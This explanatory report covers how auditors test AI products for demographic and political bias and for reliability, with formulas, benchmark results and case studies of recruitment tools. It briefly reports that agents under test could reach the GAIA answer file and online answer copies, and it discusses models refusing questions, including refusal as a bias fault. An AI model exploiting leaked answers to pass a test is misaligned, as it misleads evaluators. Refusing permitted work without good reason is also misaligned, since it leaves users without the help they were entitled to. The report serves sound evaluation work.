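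Language models choose their words partly by chance, so the same input can produce different answers. Gao and colleagues turned this randomness down to zero, which a researcher can do through an API, the connection that lets software query a model directly. Users of a finished product normally can't do this, so an auditor testing a live product should send each input several times to learn how much the answers vary by chance.

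The difference score is simple:

gap = (share of white-named candidates who get a yes − share of Black-named candidates who get a yes) × 100

For GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model, only the white-named candidate got a yes in 953 of the 24,024 pairs, and only the Black-named candidate did in 443. Both candidates got the same answer in every other pair, so those pairs don't affect the gap. The gap is (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names.

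Finally, the auditor works out the uncertainty. If names made no difference, the 1,396 pairs with different answers should split about evenly. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from that:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

Here b and c are the two counts, 953 and 443, and χ² is about 186. Values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level. Four pairs that share an advertisement are not fully independent, so Gao and colleagues also redrew the advertisements at random 2,000 times and recalculated the gap each time, which gave a 95% confidence interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points.

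Random noise alone widens the gap between the highest and lowest scores as a test compares more groups. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) tested decisions about hiring, lending and medical triage with six versions of each profile. In an early draft, they compared the gap between the highest and lowest of the six scores with the difference between two runs of an identical input. The gap was about 2.4 times as large, which they took for substantial bias. But if the noise follows a bell curve, the gap among six random scores is on average about 2.25 times the gap between two, so nearly all of the apparent bias came from comparing six scores with two.

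### What a name stands for

When an auditor changes a candidate's name from Emily to Lakisha to test for racial bias, the model can react to anything else the name suggests. Morla and colleagues point out that names also carry signals of social class and familiarity, which no name-based audit can fully separate from race. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) asked six models to fill a blank in a sentence with one of two first names. Across 300,000 responses, the models preferred names that were older, more popular, whiter and less stereotypically male, but the preference depended heavily on the sentence.

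Using many names helps, because no single unusual name can then determine the result. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) used at least 670 different full names for each racial or ethnic group. Auditors should also check that the names convey the intended race and gender. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023) tested this with human readers, who mostly recognised both. Keita and colleagues tested it with models, which were also given other clues, such as membership of a professional society. Four models identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic candidates almost every time, but the Native American candidates only 48% of the time and the white ones 8%. Otherwise, they usually answered that the race was unclear. Models may therefore treat a "white" résumé in such a test more like one with no stated race.

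A bias test can give different results when it uses different clues to signal the same group. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a study of 14.8 million prompts, by Tonneau and colleagues, in which both the size and the direction of the measured bias varied with the clue.

Removing names doesn't hide a person's background. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote 620 résumés for jobs in Sydney, varying only a paragraph on community work and interests. Nine models identified the intended ethnic background 76% of the time on average. When the clues were faint, the rate ranged from 9% to 69% depending on the model. Yet the candidates' suitability scores hardly changed in this test, and any common difference between minority and Anglo candidates was below 0.13 points out of 100.

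### What recent résumé tests found

Field experiments with human employers have mostly found discrimination against Black applicants, but many recent models slightly favour them. The table gives results from Gao and colleagues for five of their models, in percentage points. Positive numbers mean the model favoured white or male candidates.

| Model | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|
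| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |

Of the 13 models released in 2024 or later, nine significantly favoured Black names and none significantly favoured white ones. The largest gap was 3.01 points, for Llama-3.1-8B. Ten of the 12 later models tested for gender favoured women, by as much as 5.80 points for Claude 3 Haiku. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models and suggest that developers' efforts to train out bias caused it. The finding about later models is well supported, but a single model represents the earlier generation. The test also gave the models little information, showing them only the employer, job title, location and date of each advertisement.

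A model can make many arbitrary decisions and still show only a small gap between groups. Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers to the two candidates in 3,643 pairs, about 15% of the total. It said yes to only the Black-named candidate in roughly 2,180 of these pairs and to only the white-named candidate in roughly 1,460. Most of these differences cancel out in the gap, even though the candidate's name decided the outcome in each pair.

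Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found bias in favour of Black and female job candidates. Instructions to avoid bias had worked in simple tests but failed once the researchers added realistic details about the job. An auditor who tests a bare model with a short instruction could therefore pass a product that is biased in use.

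For pay, the results instead favor men. Keita and colleagues made 12 versions of each of 2,484 public résumés and asked five models to estimate a salary, each in an ordinary and a senior recruiting role. The male version got the higher average estimate in all ten combinations of model and role, by 1% to 2.8%. But besides names and pronouns, the versions differed in wording, with words such as "decisive" in male versions and "empathetic" in female ones. In a smaller test of four models, the researchers gave both versions the same wording. A male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three models in the ordinary role, but in only one in the senior role. Where the researchers could detect this effect, it explained between a third and three-fifths of the pay gap, and wording explained the rest.

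The two sets of results are compatible. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found both patterns in one experiment, where the model was more likely to hire the woman and rated her as more qualified, but recommended paying her less. An audit of a product that shortlists candidates and suggests salaries has to test each output separately.

The form of the question also affects the result. When Chen and Xiao made models choose between two résumés without allowing a tie, the selection-rate ratio against Anglo candidates was 0.39, far below the four-fifths threshold. But the models mostly chose whichever résumé came first. When ties were allowed, seven of the nine models declared a tie in at least 94% of comparisons, and the disparity disappeared. Forcing a choice is a fair way to test a product that must pick one person, but it gives misleading results for a product that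 scores candidates separately.

### Stereotype questions and free text

Multiple-choice stereotype tests, such as the widely used BBQ, require fewer resources than paired tests. They give the model a description of a situation and a question about something the description leaves out. For example, a man and a woman leave a maths exam, and the question is which of them failed. The right answer is that nobody can tell, so a model that regularly picks the woman is relying on a stereotype.

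These tests have become less useful because leading models now nearly always choose the neutral answer. That shows the models handle this kind of question well, but chatbot users rarely ask such questions. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) note in *Audit Me If You Can* that benchmarks built from templates correspond poorly to real use.

Other tests have the model write something, such as a reference letter or a description of a person, and then score the text. The scorer may count words about warmth and words about ability, measure how positive the text is, or have another model grade it. The results are easy to misread. Keita and colleagues had models write short recommendations from résumés, and those for women contained more words about warmth and fewer about drive. But the researchers had put words like these in the résumés. When they excluded those words from the count, most of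 the difference vanished, so the models were largely repeating the résumés' wording.

### Agents and the wisdom of a crowd

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks for someone, such as shopping or booking appointments. Each task involves many small choices, and no auditor can think of all the situations in which a stereotype might matter. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, generated situations from a US government list of everyday activities. In each one, GPT-5.4 played 20 invented people from every group and chose between two reasonable actions. The researchers measured the disparity as

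disparity = highest group's rate of choosing an action − lowest group's rate

In one situation, 25% of the "very conservative" characters completed the census online, compared with 100% of those in every other political group, a disparity of 0.75. The researchers collected 506 cases with a significant disparity. For instance, characters described as non-binary repeatedly chose the more private option. When the researchers reran 306 cases on two other models, the order of the groups was the same more than 90% of the time.

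The 506 cases do not show how common such bias is, because the researchers kept rewriting situations until a disparity appeared or they reached a limit. The model was also role-playing members of each group, so an agent working for a real user may behave differently.

With so many cases, someone has to decide which to investigate. Alexander and colleagues asked 500 US adults to compare cases in pairs and say which deserved review more urgently. Individuals made the same choice 52.9% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Combined, their 8,010 choices still placed 36 cases clearly higher in priority and 34 clearly lower. Participants prioritized cases with high stakes and cases where everyone in a group acted identically. The size of the disparity influenced them only when the groups were political.

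The participants also overlooked stereotypes they believed. One dismissed a result in which men called caregivers more often than women did, saying women are "more attentive to children's needs". A case in which every non-binary character refused a preprinted name tag ranked 276th out of 306. A crowd like this can point auditors to problems they missed, but a low ranking is poor evidence that a case is harmless.

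### Political bias

In tests for political bias, the auditor varies the viewpoint in the question instead of the person. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) used about 500 questions, with five versions for each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. The model GPT-5 thinking graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than another, and refusing without good reason. Scores ran from 0 (best) to 1. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reported about 30% less bias in GPT-5. The models stayed close to neutral on calm questions. Charged liberal questions led to more bias than charged conservative ones.

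Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compared answers to 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, such as one request to argue for a Democratic health policy and another to argue for a Republican one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on whether both were equally helpful and detailed, whether they acknowledged the other side, and whether the model refused. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The order was different for acknowledging opposing views, which Llama 4 did in 31% of its answers, more often than Gemini.

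Each company designed its own test and used its own model to grade the responses. To check for favouritism, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample, and the two graders agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% agreement between human graders in a similar exercise. This gives some support to the grading, but the comparison between companies is less reliable because the Claude models ran with Anthropic's standing instructions on political balance, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without them.

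In October 2026, the research studio Convovo asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7, through their APIs, to name one candidate in each of 479 US election races, three times per race. Among answers that named a Democrat or a Republican, GPT chose the Democrat in 97% and Grok chose the Republican in 92%, according to the Taiwanese news report *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026). These percentages exclude refusals, which made up 313 of GPT's 1,437 answers and 375 of Grok's 1,437. When Convovo turned off web search and listed the candidates in the question, Grok refused all three times in 441 races.

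The ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer the same question. Сизов (2026) reported in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* that OpenAI objected that the API test did not reflect what ChatGPT users experience. The objection is reasonable for claims about ChatGPT, but other companies build products on the same API. Tapan Parikh, who leads Convovo, said that simple tricks got the apps to make recommendations that largely matched the first results.

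Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, had 11 models write roughly 74,000 passages in 16 languages. The language of the request explained about five times as much systematic variation as the choice of model did in what was treated as neutral. An audit in English therefore gives little assurance about the same product in other languages.

### Tests on real users

OpenAI also applied its grading to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all answers showed signs of political bias. That total includes answers on nonpolitical subjects, such as recipes and spreadsheet formulas. OpenAI did not publish the share of answers that were political, but if it were one in 100, the same estimate would allow for bias in up to 1% of political answers.

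Outsiders can test a company's product by recruiting its users, since they can't sample its traffic. In the last days before the 2026 midterm elections, the Algorithms+Elections Project had 160 Americans send election questions from their own ChatGPT accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Repeating the questions let the project measure how much ChatGPT's answers varied by chance. Two models from different companies rated the answers on a seven-point scale from Democratic to Republican, without being given the memory setting.

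With memory on, ChatGPT's answers moved towards the user's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. This is small, and the researchers call their analysis preliminary, but a test through an API would have missed the shift because it depends on the user's past conversations. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote.

### Who decides what counts as neutral

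Most people would agree that the name on a résumé should not change the result of a résumé test. Tests for political bias have no such shared starting point, and Anthropic acknowledges that the term has no agreed definition.

OpenAI measures its models against standards that it wrote. In *Intellectual freedom by design*, the company says it has held feedback sessions with users and civil society groups from across the political spectrum, but it still makes the final decision. Another option is to ask users whether a model seems biased. Harrison (2025) reports on a Stanford study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in popular models. Agreement across parties is useful evidence, but it measures how users perceive answers, and they could rate a model as biased for stating an unwelcome fact.

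A third reference point is what elected politicians do. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen and Elderson Nosti, 2026) compares models' positions with votes in parliament. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a similar comparison with Swedish parties' positions on 107 issues. Across about 148,000 texts, five models usually ended up near the middle, while Grok differed on migration, crime and gender. But the middle of Swedish politics may not be the middle in other countries, and it shifts when parties change their positions.

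Rejecting a question about one country while answering it about another is unequal treatment, but a bias score that leaves out refusals can miss it. *Poli-Bias* (2026) gave models legally equivalent scenarios about different countries. In 22% of pairs, Qwen3.5-122B rejected the premise for only one of the two countries. Leaving out refusals and rejected premises made the model look much more even-handed. Auditors should publish the refusal rate next to the bias score and state their definition of neutral before they see any answers.

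### Ten tests on the same ten models

In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) examined whether different bias tests agree about which model is the most biased. They rebuilt ten tests of gender and occupation bias, with 268 questions in total, and ran them on ten leading models from the US, China and Europe, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.2.

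In the table, "size" is the average strength of the bias, regardless of direction. In the direction column, positive numbers mean the bias favours men or matches stereotypes, and negative numbers mean it favours women. Reliability measures how closely the model rankings from two halves of the same test match, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Test | What the model does | Size | Direction | Reliability |
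|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked Personas | Describes invented people | 0.57 | +0.57 | 0.39 |
| Hiring | Must pick one of two equal candidates | 0.39 | −0.37 | 0.56 |
| BiasLab | Agrees or disagrees with mirrored statements | 0.38 | −0.38 | 0.11 |
| WinoBias | Works out whom a pronoun refers to | 0.27 | +0.27 | 0.57 |
| OpinionQA | Answers a survey about work | 0.19 | +0.19 | 0.04 |
| Reference Letters | Writes letters for men and women | 0.14 | −0.04 | none |
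| BOLD | Continues a text | 0.06 | −0.04 | none |
| Discrim-Eval | Makes yes-or-no decisions with names swapped | 0.04 | 0.00 | none |
| BBQ | Answers questions that lack information | near 0 | none | none |
| BiasAsker | Compares two groups | near 0 | none | 0.39, due to one model |

Eight tests detected bias, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. BBQ and BiasAsker were saturated, meaning almost every model gave the neutral answer almost every time. The evidence is strongest for the first five tests because the direction of bias was also stable. The bias sizes are averages of absolute values, which random noise alone can push above zero, so the 0.04 for Discrim-Eval means little because its direction was no more consistent than chance.

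The tests ranked the models inconsistently. Kendall's W measures how similarly several tests order the same models, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical orders. Across the eight tests that detected bias, W was 0.07 (p = 0.83), while random orderings would produce about 0.12 on average. Mistral Large had the most stereotyped results of any model on both Marked Personas and WinoBias, yet no net bias on Hiring. Qwen3-235B had the largest bias on Hiring and a fairly small one on WinoBias.

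Guey and colleagues tested whether the disagreement arose because the leading models are too alike to rank. They added six older or smaller models, which should be easier to tell apart, but the tests still did not agree with one another, even about the six weaker models alone (W = 0.11, p = 0.68). Some tests did become more reliable; the reliability of Marked Personas, for example, rose from 0.39 to 0.71. Only two of the six tests used in this comparison rated the weaker group as more biased. Guey and colleagues conclude that the tests probably measure different things, though they did not run Hiring and WinoBias, their two most reliable tests, on the weaker models.

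The direction of the bias depended on the test. Models favoured women when forced to choose a person or take a side, but followed male stereotypes when they wrote freely or interpreted a pronoun. The same researchers found an even stronger effect for social class. Models picked the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 forced hiring decisions, while their free descriptions of people remained mildly stereotyped. A developer could correct one of these behaviours without changing the other.

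For age, the tests seemed to agree on a ranking (W = 0.32, p = 0.012). But this result covered only seven models, and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out tests where the models gave nearly uniform answers.

Small sets of questions are another reason for caution. Each test had between 12 and 40. A standard formula estimates how many times longer a test must be to raise its reliability from r to a target r*:

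k = r*(1 − r) ÷ [r(1 − r*)]

To reach a reliability of 0.8, Hiring would need about 38 questions instead of 12, Marked Personas about 248 instead of 40, and BiasLab about 1,000 instead of 32. These figures are rough because the reliability estimates are very uncertain.

The study has other limits. Guey and colleagues created BiasLab and the Hiring test themselves, although removing BiasLab did not change the result. They had not yet checked their rebuilt versions of the other tests against the originals. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every Hiring question, which may well be the right response, so it dropped out of the ranking. With only nine models left, the study can rule out strong agreement between the tests but not weak agreement.

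A single bias test can show that a model is biased as that test defines bias, and often in which direction, but not that one model is less biased than another in general. An employer choosing between two résumé screeners should ignore their scores on a public stereotype test and run pairs of résumés that differ only in the name through both, using its own job advertisements and cutoff. With enough pairs, it could learn which screener treats names more equally for those jobs, but not whether the rejection letters the screeners write are biased.

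## Testing whether a product performs dependably

Random variation in a language model's answers is one of the main things an auditor measures in a reliability test, because the product usually runs only once for each person. An auditor testing for bias treats the same variation as noise and has to separate it from the effect of an applicant's name.

### What an average hides

Suppose an AI agent handles refund requests for an airline and has an 80% chance of getting a given request right. Researchers summarise repeated runs with three numbers, where p is the chance of success in one run and k is the number of independent runs:

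pass@1 = p

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ (at least one success)

passᵏ = pᵏ (success every time)

Over five runs, the agent succeeds at least once 99.97% of the time but succeeds in all five only 33% of the time. The first figure matters to a programmer who can test several drafts and keep the best, but an airline whose agent issues refunds unsupervised should care about the second.

The average also hides how failures are spread across tasks:

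| | One run | At least one success in five | Success in all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A always succeeds on 80 of 100 tasks and always fails on the rest | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Agent B has an 80% chance on every task | 80% | 99.97% | 33% |

A company can find agent A's 20 bad tasks and give them to staff. Agent B could fail anywhere.

An agent's overall score can stay steady across runs while its results on individual tasks change. *AgentLens* (2026) describes five runs of one coding agent on 32 scenarios. The overall score averaged 67.3 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 0.9. Yet the agent passed 16 of the scenarios in some runs and failed them in others, while it always passed 15 and always failed one. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent passed 24 tasks at least once in five runs, but only 12 of them every time.

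Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran a larger test of AI agents on 507 business tasks, such as processing a refund or changing a hotel booking. In each task, the agent talked to a simulated customer and used the company's software. A program then checked the company's records, so an agent that promised a refund without issuing it failed. Each model attempted each task 20 times.

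Claude Opus 5 had the highest average success rate, 66.5%, and completed 47.5% of the tasks in all 20 attempts. Kimi-K3 averaged 57.4% but completed only 17.6% of the tasks every time. Qwen3.8-27B completed 89.4% of the tasks at least once and 10.9% every time. If Opus 5 had the same 66.5% chance of success on every task, it would have completed almost none of them 20 times in a row, so it resembles agent A much more than agent B.

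Success also depended on the type of work. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 69% of retail tasks but 8% of car insurance tasks, so a good result in one business is weak evidence of how the model will perform in another.

Some failures happen every time, so retrying does not fix them. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on multi-stage analysis. On one type of task, 11 of 13 agents did not get a single task right on all three attempts, and the same failures kept recurring.

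### How many tasks and how many runs

An auditor with a limited budget has to choose between testing more tasks and repeating each task more often. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two sources of uncertainty in an average success rate:

variance of the average = (variance between tasks + average variance within a task) ÷ number of tasks

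The variance within a task is p(1 − p) ÷ runs per task, so repeating tasks shrinks only that part. Suppose an agent succeeds 70% of the time on average, and its chance of success varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. The formula then gives these standard errors, which show how far the measured average would typically be from the true one:

| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Standard error |
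|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 6.5 points |
| 50 | 5 | 250 | 4.8 points |
| 50 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 4.2 points |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 3.2 points |

Testing 200 tasks once gives a better estimate of the average than testing 50 tasks any number of times. But an auditor who runs each task only once cannot tell agent A from agent B, so a reliability test needs both many tasks and repeated runs. The calculation also assumes that the tasks are a random sample of the product's real work, and more runs cannot correct a poor selection.

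Small differences between products take many runs to detect. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a study of 500 coding tasks in which detecting a 2-point improvement required about 9 runs of the whole set, and a 1-point improvement about 36.

### Consistency between identical runs

Success rates measure only part of what makes a product dependable. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Princeton researchers Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and measure these with 12 metrics. They drew on aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people. They released the work in February 2026 and later presented it at ICML, a major machine learning conference.

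The final version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The newest are Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model ran each task five times, using two benchmarks. The first, GAIA, has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The second is the airline set of τ-bench, which simulates customer service. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the set's 50 tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the remaining 26.

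Their main measure of consistency is

outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is now the share of runs in which the agent completed the task. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds, 0.36 if it succeeds 80% of the time, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. A task also scores 1 if the agent always fails. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate of the 15 agents gets only 16.7% of tasks right but has the fifth-highest outcome consistency, 0.80. The score therefore means little without the accuracy next to it.

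The formula in the first version mistakenly gave zero to every task with mixed results. The researchers corrected it after several readers noticed. The corrected score still tends to be too high when there are few runs. With five runs, an agent whose true chance of success is 50% would score 0.2 on average instead of 0, because by luck it often succeeds or fails in most of them. The Princeton researchers chose this version to describe the runs they observed, not to estimate the results of further runs. Auditors who use it to compare products should give each product the same number of runs.

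Rabanser and colleagues found low outcome consistency across all the models. They set the models' randomness to zero where they could, but results still varied, partly because rounding in a server's arithmetic can change with its workload. A product with normal randomness may be less consistent than these tests suggest.

The researchers also found that agents chose similar types of action from one run to the next but in a different order, which makes their work harder to check. The cost of a task varied too, especially on GAIA.

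### Faults and rewording

Robustness is how well the agent copes when conditions change. Rabanser and colleagues calculate it as

robustness = accuracy under the changed conditions ÷ normal accuracy

and cap the result at 1. They changed three things: whether the tools worked, how the data looked, and how the user worded the request.

In fault injection, a tester makes tools fail on purpose to see whether the agent recovers. In one study, software triggered a fault, such as a timeout or a server error, in 20% of tool calls. Most agents scored high, close to 1. But the published code retries a failed call up to three times before it reports the failure to the agent, and the retries have a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of succeeding. Only about 10% of faults survive all three retries, so about 2% of calls reach the agent as failures. The high scores are therefore weaker evidence of robustness than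 they would be if the agents had faced failures in 20% of calls.

For the data test, the researchers changed the format of the data but not its content, such as by renaming a field or writing 14:00 as 2:00 PM. Most agents handled this well too.

A paraphrase test checks whether an agent performs equally well when a user words the same request differently. GPT-4o rewrote each task as a hurried user might type it, with typos and abbreviations. One question became "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower? (most recent census)". Scores for rewording on Princeton's tracker range from 0.76 to 0.96. An agent that scores 0.76 loses about a quarter of its accuracy when tasks are reworded.

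The losses were larger on GAIA than on the airline tasks. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that this is because an airline agent has few valid actions to choose from, while an agent that misreads a web question can start the wrong search. Some of the loss could also come from the rewordings themselves. The researchers told GPT-4o to keep all the information, but their protocol does not describe checking whether it did.

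### Confidence and correctness

An unreliable agent is easier to work with if it can warn the user when it is likely to be wrong. To test whether agents can do this, Rabanser and colleagues asked each one, after every task, to rate its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100.

Calibration here means that stated confidence matches the actual success rate. Suppose an agent reports 90% confidence on 60 tasks and gets 70% of them right, then reports 60% confidence on another 40 and gets 50% right. The gaps are 20 and 10 points, and their weighted average is 16 points, so its calibration score is 1 − 0.16 = 0.84.

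Discrimination is whether the agent is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. The auditor pairs every success with every failure and calculates the share of pairs in which the success had the higher confidence. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. An agent can be well calibrated without discriminating. If it reports 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them, it is perfectly calibrated, but users can't use its confidence to decide which answers to check.

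Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models, though agents were still badly overconfident on the airline tasks. Discrimination improved on the airline tasks but stayed flat or got worse on GAIA. The most accurate agent on Princeton's tracker has an accuracy of 80.0% but a discrimination score of only 0.54.

On the airline tasks, setting aside the low-confidence cases did not make most models more accurate on the rest, though Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 improved modestly. This is a problem for companies that let an agent handle the cases it is confident about and send the others to staff.

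### Safety violations

Rabanser and colleagues use "safety" narrowly, to mean how often an agent breaks its operating rules and how much harm that could do:

safety = 1 − (chance of a violation × average severity of violations)

An agent that breaks a rule in 4% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.5 out of 1, gets a safety score of 0.98, even if the 4% includes sending a customer's private data to a stranger. For this reason, one study reports safety separately from its overall reliability score. In its tests, the most recent models broke far fewer rules than older ones, and the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. GPT-4o judged the violations, so these results also depend on how reliable GPT-4o is.

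### Small gains over 24 months

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily while this score improved only a little. Reliability gains were moderate on the airline tasks and tiny on GAIA, where Princeton researchers found GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 no more reliable than their predecessors. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

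The slow rise in reliability is partly due to how the score is built. Across the 15 agents on the tracker, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The weakest agent scores 0.92 for robustness because it has little accuracy to lose, and its repeated failures count as consistency. Better agents therefore have little room to score higher. The results for each metric are more informative than the overall trend, and they show that rewording and discrimination remain problems.

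The researchers also had to fix the test because agents could access a file containing the GAIA answers, see the benchmark's name in file paths, and find copies of the answers online. The team blocked all three before producing the final results.

Li and colleagues' tests include newer models, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. They show that succeeding repeatedly is still a problem, but they do not cover rewording or confidence. Newer models did not always score higher than older ones. GPT-6 Astra averaged 58.3%, compared with 65.4% for the older GPT-5.4.

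### Whether better models make these tests redundant

One objection is that reliability is a by-product of capability. A model that is always right is also consistent, so developers could just keep making models more accurate.

Rabanser and colleagues agree that this is true of a perfect model but reply that current agents are far from perfect and that developers keep moving to harder tasks. Until accuracy is close to 100%, two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, as agents A and B do.

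The formula for outcome consistency implies a minimum for any average success rate. If an agent succeeds 95% of the time on average, its consistency is at least 0.81, however its failures are spread. At 80%, its consistency can be anything from 0.36 to 1. The objection is therefore strong for easy tasks that agents almost always complete, and weak for the business tasks on which Opus 5 averaged 66.5%. Even for easy tasks, high accuracy on one wording of a task does not guarantee high accuracy on another.

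Another objection is that consistency is sometimes undesirable. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would score well on consistency but be useless. Rabanser and colleagues agree, and say users can leave out any of their metrics that do not suit the product.

### Deciding how reliable is reliable enough

How reliable a product must be depends on whether anyone checks its output. A programmer reviews a coding assistant's suggestions before using them, so an occasional bad one does little harm. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an unsupervised customer service agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of requests may be unacceptable.

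Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) write in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim that a product is reliable needs a definition of failure, a description of the product's operating conditions, and evidence. For a résumé screener, an auditor might define failure as a change in the shortlist decision when someone submits the same résumé again. The conditions would include the types of job and file formats. Pan and colleagues add that the evidence may stop being valid when the company changes the model, instructions or tools, so the company has to repeat the affected tests. They also count a system as successful when it detects that it lacks support for an answer and passes the case to a person.

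*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes that testers set minimum scores before the test runs begin and report each measure separately. In a single combined score, good robustness could offset poor consistency, but it would not help a customer who gets a different answer each time.

### Identical CVs with different scores

Most of these tests use agents that researchers assembled themselves, but in January and February 2026 the campaign group Privacy International tested two recruitment products that employers can buy, Manatal and Talenteria. It published the results in *Humanless Resources?* that July.

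Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026) describes tests in which two staff members served as candidates, one for a legal job and one for a technical job. The group created ten identical listings for each job and submitted the same CV once to each listing. It then submitted the CV ten times to a single listing, and repeated the ten-listing test with CVs that ChatGPT had written from the job advertisement.

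Both products gave different scores to identical CVs. Manatal scored one ChatGPT-written CV at 55% in one submission and 78% in another. On Talenteria, the group set a rule that rejected anyone who scored below 6 out of 10. Two of the ten identical legal applications scored below 6, while others scored high enough for an interview.

Talenteria did not apply the rule consistently either. It left those two low-scoring applications uncategorised instead of rejecting them, and it also left one that had scored 7 uncategorised. Among the technical applications, it rejected two that scored 2.83 but not others with the same score. A test of the language model alone would have missed this second fault, which happened after the scoring.

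Talenteria also offers video interviews run by an AI. The staff members gave the same scripted answers in 16 sessions, and scores for the legal interview ranged from 4.9 to 6.0. In some sessions, the AI asked a question twice or had to be prompted for the next one.

ChatGPT-written CVs scored higher than the candidates' own on both products, even though one ChatGPT CV still had placeholder text where the degree should have been. The largest gap on Talenteria was 3.67 points, but that is the difference between the highest ChatGPT score and the lowest human one, so the typical gap was smaller.

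These results are good evidence that the two products scored inconsistently at the time, but they don't establish how often real employers' decisions changed. The group tested only two people's details, using free trial accounts, and Manatal described its AI features as beta. Talenteria (2026) replied that it used OpenAI's GPT-4-generation models during the tests and has since moved to the GPT-5 family. It says it now extracts more specific criteria from each job description and lets recruiters override scores. Manatal did not respond.

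Talenteria also argued that human recruiters may weigh the same CV differently. That comparison is fair, and an auditor could make it by having several recruiters score the same CVs. But disagreement among recruiters would not excuse a product that rejects one application and keeps another with the same score.

### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

A product that answers factual questions can fail in another way, by inventing an answer when it should say that it does not know. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* tests models for this with 6,000 questions in six subject areas, which a language model generated from academic and industry sources. The firm calls its measure the hallucination rate:

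hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ questions the model did not answer correctly

Besides wrong answers, the denominator consists mainly of questions the model declined to answer. If a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, gets 100 wrong and declines the other 300, its rate is 100 ÷ (100 + 300), or 25%.

The hallucination rate counts wrong answers only as a share of the questions a model did not answer correctly, so a model with a higher rate can give fewer wrong answers overall. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 60% gives 60 wrong answers per 1,000 questions. A model that answers only 30% correctly and has a rate of 10% gives 70. A low rate also does not show that a model knows much. In Artificial Analysis results from earlier in 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%, while Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest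 accuracy, at 67%.

The firm therefore also publishes a net score that rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones. It runs from −100 to 100, and 0 means a model is wrong as often as it is right, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. In those earlier results, GPT-6 Astra had the highest net score, 44, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 43. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy to show differences between models. Most net scores fell as a result, so a lower score after that date does not mean a model got worse.

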